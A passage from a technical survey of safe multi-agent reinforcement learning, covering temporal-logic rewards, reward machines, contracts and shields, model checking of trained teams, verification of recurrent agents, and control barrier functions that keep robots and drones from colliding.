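Like a model checker, the learner treats each pair of robot position and automaton position as one state, so its policy can depend on whether the robot has already been to A. It updates the automaton as the robot moves and, unlike a model checker, doesn't have to build all the pairs or know the transition probabilities.

The obvious reward is 1 for each step forward in the automaton. This gives quick feedback but can teach the wrong behaviour. Say room A has two entrances. The first is easy to reach, but its door locks behind the robot, which then never gets to B. The second leads on to B, but the robot gets through it only 40% of the time. The first entrance earns 1 on every run and the second earns 0.8 on average, so the robot learns to use the first and never finishes the task. Goodall and colleagues warn that such rewards can encourage partial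 completion or endless looping.

Rewarding only completion avoids this, but discounting causes a different error. Suppose a safe route takes 12 steps and always succeeds, while a shortcut past C takes 5 steps and succeeds 80% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the safe route has a value of 0.28 and the shortcut 0.47. A factor above about 0.97 would reverse the choice, but in an unknown environment nobody knows the route lengths in advance.

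Researchers call this line of work logically constrained reinforcement learning, after *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The reward scheme in a follow-up paper, *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019), can make an agent favor a short path over a high probability of success, according to Hammond, Abate and colleagues in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021).

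Their own scheme gives a reward of 1 at every step in an accepting position, here "Done so far", and discounts only at those steps, so the time taken to reach that position no longer affects the return. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a run that stays in "Done so far" forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so the safe route has a value of 10 and the shortcut a value of 8.

The discount factor γ still has to be close enough to 1. Suppose the robot can always reach one parking place, but a slow conveyor there carries it into C after 50 steps. Parking there earns 9.95 and violates the formula every time, while a permanently safe place that the robot reaches with probability 0.99 earns only 9.9. Any γ above about 0.912 makes the safe place earn more. Hammond and colleagues prove that a suitable γ always exists, but it depends on the environment, which the agent does not know.

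Ordinary update rules can also fail when most steps have no discount. If two hallway squares both start with a mistaken value of 5, a robot walking back and forth between them keeps copying each square's 5 onto the other, and the error never fades. Hammond and colleagues therefore delay each update until the robot receives a reward or reaches a state whose value is 0.

Some formulas, such as "eventually stay in A forever", also require giving the agent an extra action, because no finite part of a run shows whether the final stay has begun. The agent uses this action to declare that it has begun, and leaving A afterwards counts as failure.

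### Reward machines

A reward machine is a similar automaton with rewards attached to its moves, and it suits tasks that end. *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2020) defines it by a set of states, an initial state, a set of events, a rule for which event leads to which state, and a reward for each move between states. The paper's machines give a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

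The standard learning algorithm keeps a separate Q-table for each state of the machine. After every step, it updates all the tables, including those for states the machine is not in. If the robot reaches B before it has visited A, it gets no reward. But the table for "needs B" still records that this step would have finished the task, so the robot can use what it learned once it has visited A.

### What convergence promises

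The basic result covers one agent in a finite MDP. A suitable algorithm, such as one that stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action, converges to a policy that satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability. With reward machines, the table-based algorithm instead converges to the policy with the highest discounted reward. That policy may finish the task faster but less reliably than the policy most likely to finish it.

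Even the best policy can have a low probability of satisfying the formula. In one of Goodall and colleagues' examples, that probability is only 70%. The result also holds only in the limit, so it does not guarantee any particular success rate after a million episodes. Nor does it keep the robot safe during learning, because a robot without a model finds out that C is forbidden by going there.

No such convergence guarantee exists for deep networks in general. Hammond and colleagues prove convergence for some approximate learners, which they say no earlier work on LTL had done even for one agent. However, their proof assumes that the value estimates are linear in a fixed set of features, and a deep value network's estimates are not.

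### Several agents and several formulas

Almanac, an algorithm by Hammond and colleagues, extends the method to Markov games. It runs one automaton for each formula and maximises a weighted sum of the probabilities of satisfying the formulas.

A weighted sum can trade safety for success. If "never collide" and "deliver the parcel" both have weight 1, a team that never collides and delivers half the time scores 1.5. A team that avoids collisions in 80% of runs and delivers in 90% scores 1.7, so Almanac would rank it higher. With a weight of 3 on safety, the first team would score higher, 3.5 to 3.3, but an engineer cannot know beforehand what weight is enough.

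If each agent stores only its own policy, Almanac converges to a local optimum, which is a Nash equilibrium but not always the best one. The team can end up like the pair in Garrido-Merchán's game that settled for 4 instead of 10. To reach the global optimum, every agent must store the whole joint policy and draw the same random numbers as its teammates, so that all compute the same joint action and each performs its own part. In both versions, the agents observe the full state.

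The theorem has eight conditions and allows for an approximation error. One condition is that the team can get from every combined state to every other under any policy. No robot can go from "Failed" back to "Needs A", so the condition excludes even the three-room task unless the restart between episodes counts as a move.

Hammond and colleagues tested Almanac on random games with one to five agents and one or two formulas, using PRISM to compute the true optimum. After 5,000 episodes, the team's score averaged about 0.2 below the optimum, and 0.54 below in the worst group of games. Convergence in the limit therefore does not guarantee a near-optimal result after a training run of practical length. PRISM failed on the larger games, and with five agents and two formulas it could not handle more than 32 states within 12 hours and 16 GB of memory.

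### When a team task splits

Neary and colleagues avoid the joint problem by giving each agent its own reward machine. In their main example, agent 1 has to reach a goal behind a red barrier. It first presses a yellow button, which lets agent 2 reach a green button. The green button lets agent 3 join agent 2, and the two press the red button together to open the barrier.

Each agent's machine is a projection of the team's machine. The designer lists the events that concern the agent, and an algorithm merges all stages that differ only in other events. Agent 1's machine becomes "press yellow, wait for red, go to the goal".

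A projection can lose something essential. Suppose robot 1 must visit A before robot 2 visits B. If robot 2's list contains only its own arrival at B, its machine allows it to go there first. The split is correct under these conditions:

- **Same task.** Running the individual machines side by side must allow exactly the same sequences of events, with the same rewards, as the team's machine. An algorithm can check this. If the check fails, the designer adds events to the agents' lists, such as robot 1's arrival at A to robot 2's list.
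- **Local detection.** An event must occur exactly when every agent that has it on its list detects it from its own state. A single event "both robots are in the same square" fails this test, because neither robot can tell from its own position whether it is happening. The designer would need a separate event for each square.
- **Synchronisation.** Agents that share an event must confirm it with one another before moving on, which requires communication.

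Neary and colleagues also assume that each agent's movements depend only on its own state and action. They then prove that the team completes its task exactly when every agent completes its part. If agent i succeeds with probability pᵢ while the whole team is acting, the team's probability p satisfies

p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1) ≤ p ≤ the smallest pᵢ

With three agents at 0.95 each, the team succeeds at least 85% of the time. With ten, the lower bound drops to 50%.

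The split lets each agent train alone, which avoids the problem of teammates changing as they learn. Whenever an agent needs a teammate's confirmation, a simulated signal arrives with probability 0.3 per step. On a 10 × 10 grid, ten agents quickly learned to meet at one place and then go to separate goals, while two independent-learning methods failed within the allowed training time. A central learner would have had to store about two billion values for just three agents. However, an agent's success rate with simulated teammates is not the pᵢ in the bound, since real teammates may be slower or fail.

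Later methods choose the split automatically. *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) introduced LOTaD, which tries several candidate splits during training.

### Contracts for agents with different abilities

Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, remove the search for a split and also decide which agent does what. Their contracts differ from the promises in contract-based shields, which restrict actions. Each one contains:

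- the events that someone must bring about
- an automaton that tracks when each event is due
- a time limit for each event
- a minimum probability of success for each event
- a rule for choosing which event comes next

An agent may assume that its teammates stay idle while it works, but it must bring about the event in time with at least the required probability, even from the worst state in which the team could hand over to it.

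Klukas and Neary prove that a team automaton splits exactly into one three-position automaton per event. The one for "visit B" starts as "armed", becomes "active" once the robot has visited A, and ends as "resolved". If the same event occurs twice in a task, each occurrence gets its own automaton, so different agents can handle them. Klukas and Neary also prove that agents that satisfy separate contracts satisfy the combined contract, provided the assignment is feasible. An assignment that requires one knight to hold down two plates at once, for example, is not feasible. If six events in a row each succeed with probability 0.99, the team succeeds at least 94% of the time.

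The first theorem requires a path to completion from every position of the team automaton, so the automaton cannot have a "Failed" position. A prohibition such as "never C" can therefore matter only indirectly, by lowering the probability of success.

The training algorithm assigns events to agents, trains each agent by tabular Q-learning, measures its success and then revises the assignments. Klukas and Neary tested it on small teams:

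| Task | Agents | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess-Maze | 3 | King, knight and rook open gates so that the king can reach a throne | Completed in one recorded run |
| Cooperative Buttons | 3 | Press buttons to clear the way to a goal | 100% success |
| Four Buttons | 2 | Press four buttons, yellow before red | 100% success |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 2 | Two cooks make and deliver soup | 100% success |

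In Chess-Maze, the king initially had to press a yellow plate and succeeded only 1% of the time. The algorithm switched the team to another path and gave several of the tasks there to the knight and the rook.

The 100% figures come from five training runs per task, each with 50 final tests. For a single trained team, 50 successes in a row rule out only failure rates above 5.8%, at 95% confidence. Klukas and Neary say their success estimates are "not certified", because a contract concerns the worst starting state, while tests measure an average. They have proved that satisfied contracts combine, but not that the trained agents satisfy them.

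The comparison methods, including LOTaD, took about 7 to 11 times as long to train, but they used neural networks instead of tables, so the difference does not show how much time the contracts themselves save. The contract-based method also runs one event at a time and assumes that idle agents never get in the way. Agents in Chess-Maze can share a square, so the experiment could not have revealed a collision.

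### The same task with a shield

Four Buttons shows how this guarantee differs from a shield's. Pressing the red button before the yellow one makes the task impossible to complete. Each move goes as intended with probability 0.98 and slips to each side with probability 0.01. If the shortest path to the yellow button passes right beside the red one, a single slip toward the red button presses it.

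| | Contract requiring 98% success | Shield that tolerates no risk |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Agents may press red first many times | Red never comes first |
| After training | Allows the short way, with its 1% risk | Forces a detour |
| Completing the task | At least 98% of the time, if the agents satisfy the contract | No guarantee |
| Knowledge required | Event labels and a place to practise | A correct model of the possible moves |

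If there is no detour, the shield keeps the team from ever reaching the yellow button, while a team that accepts the risk gets there 99% of the time. If there is a detour, an engineer can combine a shield for "never red before yellow" with a reward for pressing all four buttons. Goodall and colleagues favour separating safety from reward in this way, because otherwise an update that improves one may worsen the other.

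## Can a trained team be verified before deployment?

An engineer may want to formally verify a team of agents before deploying it, however the agents were trained. For a single policy, one way to do this is to build the Markov chain of states the policy can reach and pass it to a model checker. The same method works for a team, because the agents' policies together form one joint policy.

### Model checking the joint policy

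*Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023) extended COOL-MC to cooperative teams. In each state, the tool computes each agent's observation, queries each agent's network for an action and combines the actions into a joint action. The rest of the procedure is the same as for one agent.

Their largest test is a factory with four machines and two jobs, where a separate deep Q-network controls each machine. Two machines must not work on the same job at once, some operations have to come before others, and each operation has a 10% chance of delay. The full MDP has about 10 million states and 2 billion transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on it after 22 minutes. The trained team reaches fewer than 12,000 of those states.

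*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) adapts the method to games in which agents take turns. An extra variable in the model records whose turn it is, and the tool queries only that agent's network. The agents no longer need a common goal, so the method also covers opponents.

| Team | States in the full model | States in the chain | Time (seconds) | Result |
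|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory, 4 machines | 10,331,493 | 11,629 | 8,440 | Finishes all jobs with probability 0.58 |
| Factory, 4 machines | 10,331,493 | 11,479 | 6,432 | Two machines collide on a job with probability 0.22 |
| Trains, 3 agents | 217 | 11 | 7 | All arrive with probability 0.99 |
| Coin collecting, 3 agents taking turns | Not reported | 199 | 47 | Agents collide with probability 0.36 |
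| Pokémon battle, late stage, 2 agents taking turns | 31,502,736 | 6,720 | 401 | Agent 1 uses its healing potion with probability 0.65 |
| Slot machines, 100 agents taking turns | Too large to check | 100 | 296 | Agent 1 never loses |

Several of these teams perform badly, and neither paper tried to train good ones, but an engineer would at least learn of the poor performance before deployment. The method can also show how much room a team has to improve. The full model of the trains is small enough for Storm to compute the best arrival probability that any joint policy could achieve. This is also 0.99, so further training could hardly improve the result.

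The number of agents limits the method separately from the number of states, because for every state the tool runs through all the joint actions in the model, although the team will take only one. Gross and colleagues measured this on the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in which neighbours at a round table share forks. With two actions each, 18 philosophers have 262,144 joint actions per state, and 18 was the most the tool could handle. Checking the full model without trained policies failed at 11 philosophers. Each network needs only one query per state, so a better way of building the chain could raise the limit.

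Having the agents take turns avoids this growth in joint actions, which is how Gross reached 100 agents, compared with 23 for the full model. But the chain for 100 agents has only 100 states and 100 transitions, so it is close to a single sequence of moves. It is little evidence that the method would work for 100 robots that get in one another's way. In the Pokémon game, where the two agents' choices constantly affect each other, verifying a battle from the beginning produced no result in 24 hours.

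Because the chain includes the networks' actual behavior, it can also include interference with their inputs. Gross and colleagues added small, deliberately misleading changes to every agent's observations. In the factory, this raised the probability of running out of money from 0.004 to 0.1. Placing a denoiser, a network trained to remove such changes, in front of each agent brought the probability back to 0.004. When there was no attack, the original team of philosophers never starved or reached for the same fork, but adding denoisers made it certain that one or the other would eventually happen. A safety component can therefore break a team that was safe without it, so the engineer has to verify the two together.

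These results are not worst-case bounds, because they cover only one method of attack and a different change of the same size might do more harm. Verifying a team this way requires a finite model and memoryless policies, as COOL-MC does with one agent. It also requires that the agents' combined observations reveal the full state.

### Agents with memory in a continuous world

Since 2018, a group around Alessio Lomuscio at Imperial College London has described the networks and their environment by linear constraints instead of listing states. In 2019, Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues verified a single agent with a recurrent network over a limited number of steps. In 2020, Akintunde, Botoeva, Kouvaros and Lomuscio verified teams, but only with memoryless networks and again over a limited number of steps. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025)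 verify teams of agents with memory against properties in full LTL.

In their model, x is the state of the environment and hᵢ is the memory of agent i. At each step, the agent's network turns its observation oᵢ(x) and its memory into an action and a new memory:

(aᵢ, hᵢ′) = rᵢ(oᵢ(x), hᵢ)

The environment can then move to any state in a set τ(x, a₁, …, aₙ), which might contain every position the wind could push a robot to. These states have no probabilities attached, so a requirement holds only if every possible run satisfies it.

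If the networks and the environment are piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are, requirements over a fixed number of steps are decidable. The verifier writes one copy of the constraints for each step and uses a solver to search for a run that violates the requirement. The number of variables grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the search can take exponential time. If the number of steps is unbounded, the problem is undecidable in general, because positions and memories are real numbers and the system can have infinitely many states. Pnueli and Rosner's undecidability result is different because it concerns finding policies, whereas here the policies are given.

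### Bounds first, exact search if necessary

For a fixed number of steps, Hosseini and colleagues begin with bound propagation through time, which pushes ranges for the environment and the agents' memories through one step after another. Their example is a tiny recurrent network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and a memory z that starts at 0. At each step it computes

z′ = relu( relu(x₂ − x₁) − relu(x₁ + x₂) + z )

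The first inner unit lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 2. Interval arithmetic ignores the relation between them, so its upper bound on z grows by 1 at every step. This proves that z is at most 2 after two steps, but does not answer the question after three. In fact z never rises above 0, because the second unit is always at least as large as the first.

To prove this, the verifier switches to mixed-integer linear programming, an exact method for solving linear constraints in which some variables are yes-or-no choices. Each ReLU needs one such choice per step, between active and inactive. The earlier bounds can settle some of these choices in advance. Here x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the second unit is always active and needs no choice. The solver then proves that z stays at 0.

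For requirements without a time limit, the framework uses bounded model checking, which tries to settle a question about endless runs by examining finite ones. It combines three techniques:

| Technique | How it works | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolling | Examines all runs up to k steps | Can prove "eventually" and refute "always" |
| Lasso search | Looks for a run that returns to an earlier state and memory without reaching the goal, and so can repeat forever | Can refute "eventually" |
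| Inductive invariant | Looks for a set of states and memories that no run leaves | Can prove "always" |

If none of them succeeds within the search limit, the verifier returns "unknown". The undecidability result means this is unavoidable for some systems. Lasso search also needs the exact constraints, because a set that is too large could contain a loop that no real run follows, and the verifier would then reject a good policy.

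### What the framework has verified

Hosseini and colleagues verified networks that control a cart balancing a pole. They proved that a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps the pole within each of four angle limits forever if the cart starts in the centre with the pole upright. Each proof took less than 12 seconds. A network with a single layer of 32 units was harder to verify. The tool proved the strictest angle limit in 41 seconds but timed out on two looser ones, although meeting the strictest limit implies meeting the others.

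They compared running times on a simulated moon lander with a network of two 32-unit layers. The requirement limits the lander's tilt after a given number of steps, and the ranges cover three different limits:

| Steps ahead | Method from 2019 (seconds) | Method from 2023 (seconds) | New method (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195–211 | 13–20 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 10 | No result in 10,000 | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

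The paper claims a roughly tenfold speed-up over the 2023 method for longer runs, but the measured speed-up at ten steps is about fourfold. The speed-up was larger for the shortest runs because bound propagation alone was enough for them.

All of these tests involve one agent. The only test with a team used two or four agents that had to spread out over an equal number of landmarks without colliding. It covered at most nine steps, and the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. The test checked two formulas. One requires the first agent to reach a landmark and stay there for a while, and the other requires it to keep returning to one. Neither formula concerns collisions, so the experiment did not test whether the team is safe.

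The reported outcomes are also inconsistent. The "stay" formula held and the "return" formula failed, but under the paper's time limits, an agent that satisfies the first must satisfy the second. The two labels may have been swapped. The framework can express team requirements, but the evidence for it is much weaker for teams than for single agents.

The environments also contain trigonometric functions, which the experiments replaced with piecewise-linear approximations. A proof about the approximation applies to the original dynamics only if the model allows for the approximation error.

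### Checking against an opponent

A trained team may also have to cope with agents outside its control. PRISM-games can calculate what a coalition of players can achieve in a stochastic game however the others behave, but it works with finite sets of states. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making*, a 2022 overview, describes a successor model for systems such as self-driving cars, called a neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic game, and defines it for any number of agents. In these games, neural networks handle perception, and conventional rules or calculated strategies handle the decisions.

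*Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of two cars looking for parking spaces in a square area. Positions are continuous, but a network assigns each one to one of 16 cells. The model uses the network's actual output, so if the network puts a position near a border in the wrong cell, the model includes that mistake.

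The aim is to find the highest expected return that one car can guarantee against an opponent that tries to minimise it. The algorithm starts with an estimate V for every state and repeatedly updates it:

V(s) ← max over u₁, min over u₂ of E[ r + βV(s′) ]

Here u₁ and u₂ are the two players' possibly random choices of action, E is the expected value, r is the reward and β is a discount factor. A computer cannot update infinitely many positions one by one, so Yan and colleagues divide the space into finitely many regions and keep V constant on each. They prove that the updated V is also constant on each of finitely many regions, and that the estimates converge.

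To find the regions, the algorithm must compute which positions the perception network assigns to each cell. This is the same kind of calculation as enumerating a policy's unsafe inputs, which is feasible only for small networks. The method also assumes that both players know the full state when they choose their actions. Yan and colleagues point out that no general algorithms exist for the partially observable version. For larger groups, they suggest forming two coalitions with opposite goals, but a coalition whose members all know the full state is effectively under central control.

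A policy with a guaranteed return can also be unsafe. At the doorway, robot 1 can secure an expected reward of 1.67 against a hostile robot 2 by entering with probability 1/6, but robot 2 can still cause a collision one time in six. To bound the probability of a collision, the engineer has to define the game's payoff in terms of collisions.

Assuming that the other agents are hostile is often too pessimistic. In *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) let the agents have separate goals and look for equilibria over a limited number of steps. These include correlated equilibria, in which each agent is assigned an action based on a shared signal and none gains by deviating. For example, a coin toss can decide which robot goes through the doorway, which prevents collisions and earns the team 8 on average. For longer games,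 they show that calculating backwards from the last step can produce arbitrarily bad equilibria, and they propose an approximate method instead.

The methods in these two papers compute new strategies rather than verifying ones that agents have already learned, so their guarantees apply to a trained team only if it adopts the computed strategies.

### Can each agent be checked separately?

All these methods analyse the team as a whole, which becomes expensive as it grows. Marzari and colleagues define verification for cooperative teams in a way that avoids this. Each agent i has a recurrent policy fᵢ, an observation oᵢ and a set of feasible memories, meaning those that a real history could produce. Y is the set of outputs that violate the team's property. The team fails if

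fᵢ(hᵢ, oᵢ) is in Y for some agent i and some feasible memory hᵢ

An engineer can then run one query per agent, in parallel, and the team is as safe as its least safe agent. Ten agents require ten queries instead of one that covers every combination of their memories.

The weakness is that Y contains the outputs of a single agent, while a collision depends on a combination. At the doorway, entering is safe if the other robot waits, so whether it belongs in Y has no obvious answer. Suppose one team consists of two robots that both enter, and in another team robot 1 enters while robot 2 waits:

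| Outputs that count as violations | Both enter (unsafe) | Only robot 1 enters (safe) |
|---|---|---|
| None, since entering is not unsafe in itself | Passes | Passes |
| Entering, for either robot | Fails | Fails |
| Entering, for robot 2 only | Fails | Passes |

With the first choice, every individual check passes even though the robots collide. The second choice catches the collision but also rejects a safe team. Only the third gives the right answer for both teams, because it includes the guarantee that robot 2 will wait. The definition uses the same Y for all agents, so expressing such a guarantee directly would require a separate set Yᵢ for each agent.

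Robots can also coordinate through memory in ways that separate checks miss. Suppose two robots each count steps, and robot 1 enters only on odd steps and robot 2 only on even ones, so they never collide. Each robot still has a feasible memory in which it enters, so checking the robots separately cannot distinguish this team from one whose robots enter at the same time. A verifier would have to account for which memories can occur together.

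Marzari and colleagues list both problems as open questions. They ask when checks of individual agents are enough to guarantee the team's safety, and how verification should account for coordination implicit in the agents' memories.

The contracts of Adalat and colleagues suggest a partial answer to the first question. Separate checks are enough if each agent has its own guarantee to meet and the guarantees together imply the team's requirement. An engineer could take a certified contract, define Yᵢ as every action that agent i's shield would block, and verify that each trained network never chooses an action in its own Yᵢ in any situation the contract covers. If every network passed, the shields would never intervene, and the team could run without them as long as the model was correct.

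## How are moving robots kept apart when states and actions are continuous?

A discrete shield for a drone would need a finite grid of positions, speeds and tilts. With eight state variables and ten values for each, the grid for one drone has 100 million cells. Control engineers usually replace the grid with a control barrier function, a formula that assigns a number h(x) to every state x.

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, review the standard theory. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 form a set C, which has to lie inside the safe set. At every state in C, the system must have some permitted control under which

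dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

where dh/dt is the rate of change of h, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = h. Far from the border of C, h may fall quickly. On the border, h is 0 and may not fall at all. A system that starts in C and always uses controls that meet this condition therefore stays in C, under mild smoothness conditions. C is the continuous-time version of an inductive invariant.

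### A vehicle approaching a wall

Suppose a vehicle must stay at least 1 metre from a wall, and d is its distance from the wall in metres. If the controller directly sets the speed v towards the wall, h = d − 1 is enough. Since h falls at the rate v, the condition with α(h) = h is v ≤ d − 1. The vehicle may approach at 4 metres per second when 5 metres away, but only at 1 metre per second when 2 metres away.

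For a car that cannot change speed instantly, the barrier must also exclude states from which a crash is unavoidable, as the winning set did for the discrete braking car. It therefore has to subtract the stopping distance. If the brakes can slow the car by b metres per second squared, then

h = d − 1 − v²/(2b)

and the condition limits the acceleration a:

a ≤ −b + bh/v

Full braking always satisfies this when h is at least 0, so the car always has a permitted control. With b = 5 and a speed of 10, the limits are:

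| Distance to the wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 31 m | 20 | 5 |
| 21 m | 10 | 0 (keep speed) |
| 16 m | 5 | −2.5 |
| 11 m | 0 | −5 (full braking) |

A safety filter can correct a learned policy's controls before they reach the car. Given a proposed control u₀, the filter chooses the control u that minimises ‖u − u₀‖² among those that meet the barrier condition. At 16 metres, it leaves a proposed acceleration of −3 unchanged but replaces 1 with −2.5. If the controls enter the equations of motion linearly, as they do for many vehicles, the condition is linear in u and this minimisation is a quadratic program, for which fast solvers exist.

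The guarantee depends on the model of the brakes. On a wet road with b = 4, the car at 11 metres would need 12.5 metres to stop and would hit the wall at about 3.5 metres per second. The guarantee also assumes that the controller reacts continuously. If the speed-controlled vehicle at 5 metres held its permitted 4 metres per second for two seconds, it would hit the wall. A discrete-time barrier accounts for the delay, but *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (2025) notes that the barrier's condition may be non-linear in the control, which makes such barriers harder to construct.

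### Learning behind the filter

Like a shield, the filter can protect a reinforcement learner starting with the first episode. In 2019, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues combined barrier functions with single-agent reinforcement learning in this setting. *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) groups their work with methods for systems with unknown dynamics, and notes that such methods usually assume the barrier function is given.

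In the braking example, suppose the data show only that b lies between 4 and 5. The filter has to assume 4, so full braking starts at 13.5 metres instead of 11. More data can narrow the range and let the car drive less cautiously. As with robust shields for finite models, the guarantee fails if the true value lies outside the range.

### Who has to yield?

Now two robots drive towards each other in a corridor, at speeds v₁ and v₂ that they set directly. Their gap g must stay above 1 metre. With h = g − 1, the condition is

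v₁ + v₂ ≤ g − 1

At a gap of 5 metres, the two speeds may add up to 4 metres per second. A central controller can divide this total as it likes. Without one, each robot has to assume something about the other. Garg and colleagues list several assumptions from the literature, for example that the other robot keeps its velocity or actively gives chase. The choice matters a good deal:

| What each robot assumes about the other | Its own speed limit | Combined speed if both drive at the limit |
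|---|---|---|
| It takes half of the total | 2 | 4 (allowed) |
| It gives chase at its top speed of 3 | 1 | 2 (allowed, but slow) |
| It keeps its present speed of 0 | 4 | 8 (not allowed) |

The last row repeats the mistake of checking two policy updates separately and then installing both.

If two robots share the constraint between them equally, each can meet its share with every neighbour at once by stopping, so the filter always has a solution. For robots that can stop instantly, this rule provably keeps any number of them apart.

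A robot with limited brakes and motors may be unable to satisfy all its pairwise constraints at once. If fast neighbours close in from both sides, one constraint may require it to accelerate left and the other to accelerate right. Garg and colleagues warn that hand-designed barriers often fail to account for braking and motor limits, and the optimisation problem can then have no solution.

Equal shares can also cause deadlock. The two robots in the corridor slow down as they approach and stay stuck facing each other. They satisfy the safety property, but neither reaches its goal.

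Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) address both problems in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*. Their controller includes a yielding matrix, which describes how the robots influence one another and lets some give way more than others. The paper derives conditions on this matrix, and on the controller that steers the robots to their goals, under which deadlock cannot occur.

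To keep the optimisation solvable, the method lets the robots miss the barrier condition by some amount, called the slack, at a penalty. The slack has a proven finite bound, and the safety margin is enlarged to compensate. In the corridor, if the slack never exceeds 0.5 metres per second, h cannot fall below −0.5, so a required gap of 1.5 metres keeps the real gap at 1 metre or more. Raising the penalty does not remove the part of the slack caused by limited braking. The experiments were simulations.

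### Learning a barrier for each robot

Finding a barrier by hand is hard for vehicles with complicated dynamics, and using one can be slow. Qin and colleagues estimate that an earlier handcrafted method would need 36 seconds per step for 32 drones, or 70 hours for one run. Their method, which learns the barrier and the policy together, took about 200 seconds.

Each robot i has a barrier network hᵢ that takes as input the robot's own state and its observations of nearby robots. If every robot starts with hᵢ ≥ 0 and always meets the barrier condition, no two robots ever get too close. Qin and colleagues compare this to a contract, because the rate of change of hᵢ also depends on what the neighbours do.

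The training loss adds up these penalties over sampled states:

- **Starting states:** max(0, 0.01 − hᵢ)
- **Dangerous states:** max(0, 0.01 + hᵢ)
- **States with hᵢ ≥ 0:** max(0, 0.01 − dhᵢ/dt − α(hᵢ))

For example, a dangerous state that the network wrongly scores at 0.2 adds a penalty of 0.21. Another term keeps the policy close to a conventional controller that steers towards the goal.

The networks accept any number of neighbours, so Qin and colleagues could train eight drones and copy the weights to 1,024. During tests, a drone whose action broke the barrier condition adjusted it by gradient descent. The table gives the safety rate, which is the share of time that the average drone spent at a safe distance from the others:

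| Drones | Maze, no adjustment | Maze, with adjustment | Tunnel, no adjustment | Tunnel, with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.92% | 99.98% |
| 32 | 98.69% | 99.87% | 98.66% | 99.88% |
| 1,024 | 97.41% | 99.56% | 97.27% | 99.46% |

A rate of 99.56% means that four or five of the 1,024 drones are too close to another at any given moment, so most runs of that size would include collisions.

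Qin and colleagues say they cannot guarantee complete safety, because the conditions may fail in states that training did not cover. They prove a statistical bound on how often a trained barrier fails on new trajectories, but it holds only if those trajectories come from the same distribution as the training data. They collect new data with each updated policy to keep the training distribution close to the one the policy produces. Going from eight drones to 1,024 changes the distribution, so the bound does not carry over to the largest tests.

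### Graph networks and larger teams

*Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (Zhang, Garg and Fan, 2023) represents the team as a graph whose nodes are the robots and the obstacle points their laser scanners detect. Edges link each robot to everything within its sensing radius. Node labels let the networks distinguish cooperating robots from obstacles, which the networks of Qin and colleagues could not do. The barrier network also learns to give little weight to neighbours near the limit of a robot's sensing range, so h barely jumps when one leaves that range.

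Training used 16 robots, and testing used up to 1,024 cars or 4,096 drones. A robot counted as a success only if it reached its goal without colliding, which is a stricter measure than the safety rate. With more than 1,000 robots, at least half still succeeded, while the success rates of the comparison methods fell to almost zero.

Much of the decline came from robots meeting more often. When Zhang, Garg and Fan kept density constant and limited each trip to 4 units of distance, the lowest success rates were 97.1% for simple cars, 99.7% for cars with a realistic turning model and 99.5% for drones. Team size alone is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and a large team whose robots rarely meet may be easier to control than a small, crowded one.

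The method assumes that robots know their neighbours' velocities, which are hard to measure accurately. The robots also don't coordinate, and can deadlock.

Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) extended the theory in *GCBF+* and tested the method on real drones. They prove that a single valid graph barrier is enough to keep a team of any size safe. But they call their trained network a "candidate" barrier, so the theorem applies to it only if it meets the conditions for a valid barrier.

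More recent work extends this approach in several directions:

- *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* combines graph barriers with reinforcement learning, and does not need a ready-made policy for reaching the goals.
- *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (2026) shares one barrier network among robots with different abilities, and evaluates the condition with each robot's own dynamics and control limits.
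- *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) uses GCBF+ as the controller for robots with temporal logic tasks. It leaves obstacles out of its scalability tests because GCBF+ is known to deadlock around them.

### Encouraged by training or proved?

A training loss of zero shows only that a barrier meets its conditions at the sampled states. A proof must show that h is negative in all unsafe states, including those not sampled, and that wherever h is at least 0, some permitted control meets the condition on dh/dt. This is harder than bounding a network's output, because dh/dt depends on the network's gradient multiplied by the system's dynamics.

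In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues extend bound propagation to the neural network's gradient and use it in a branch-and-bound search. They divide the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions). In each simplex, they combine linear bounds on the network's value, its gradient and the dynamics to bound the barrier conditions. If these bounds don't settle whether the conditions hold, the researchers split the simplex along its longest edge.

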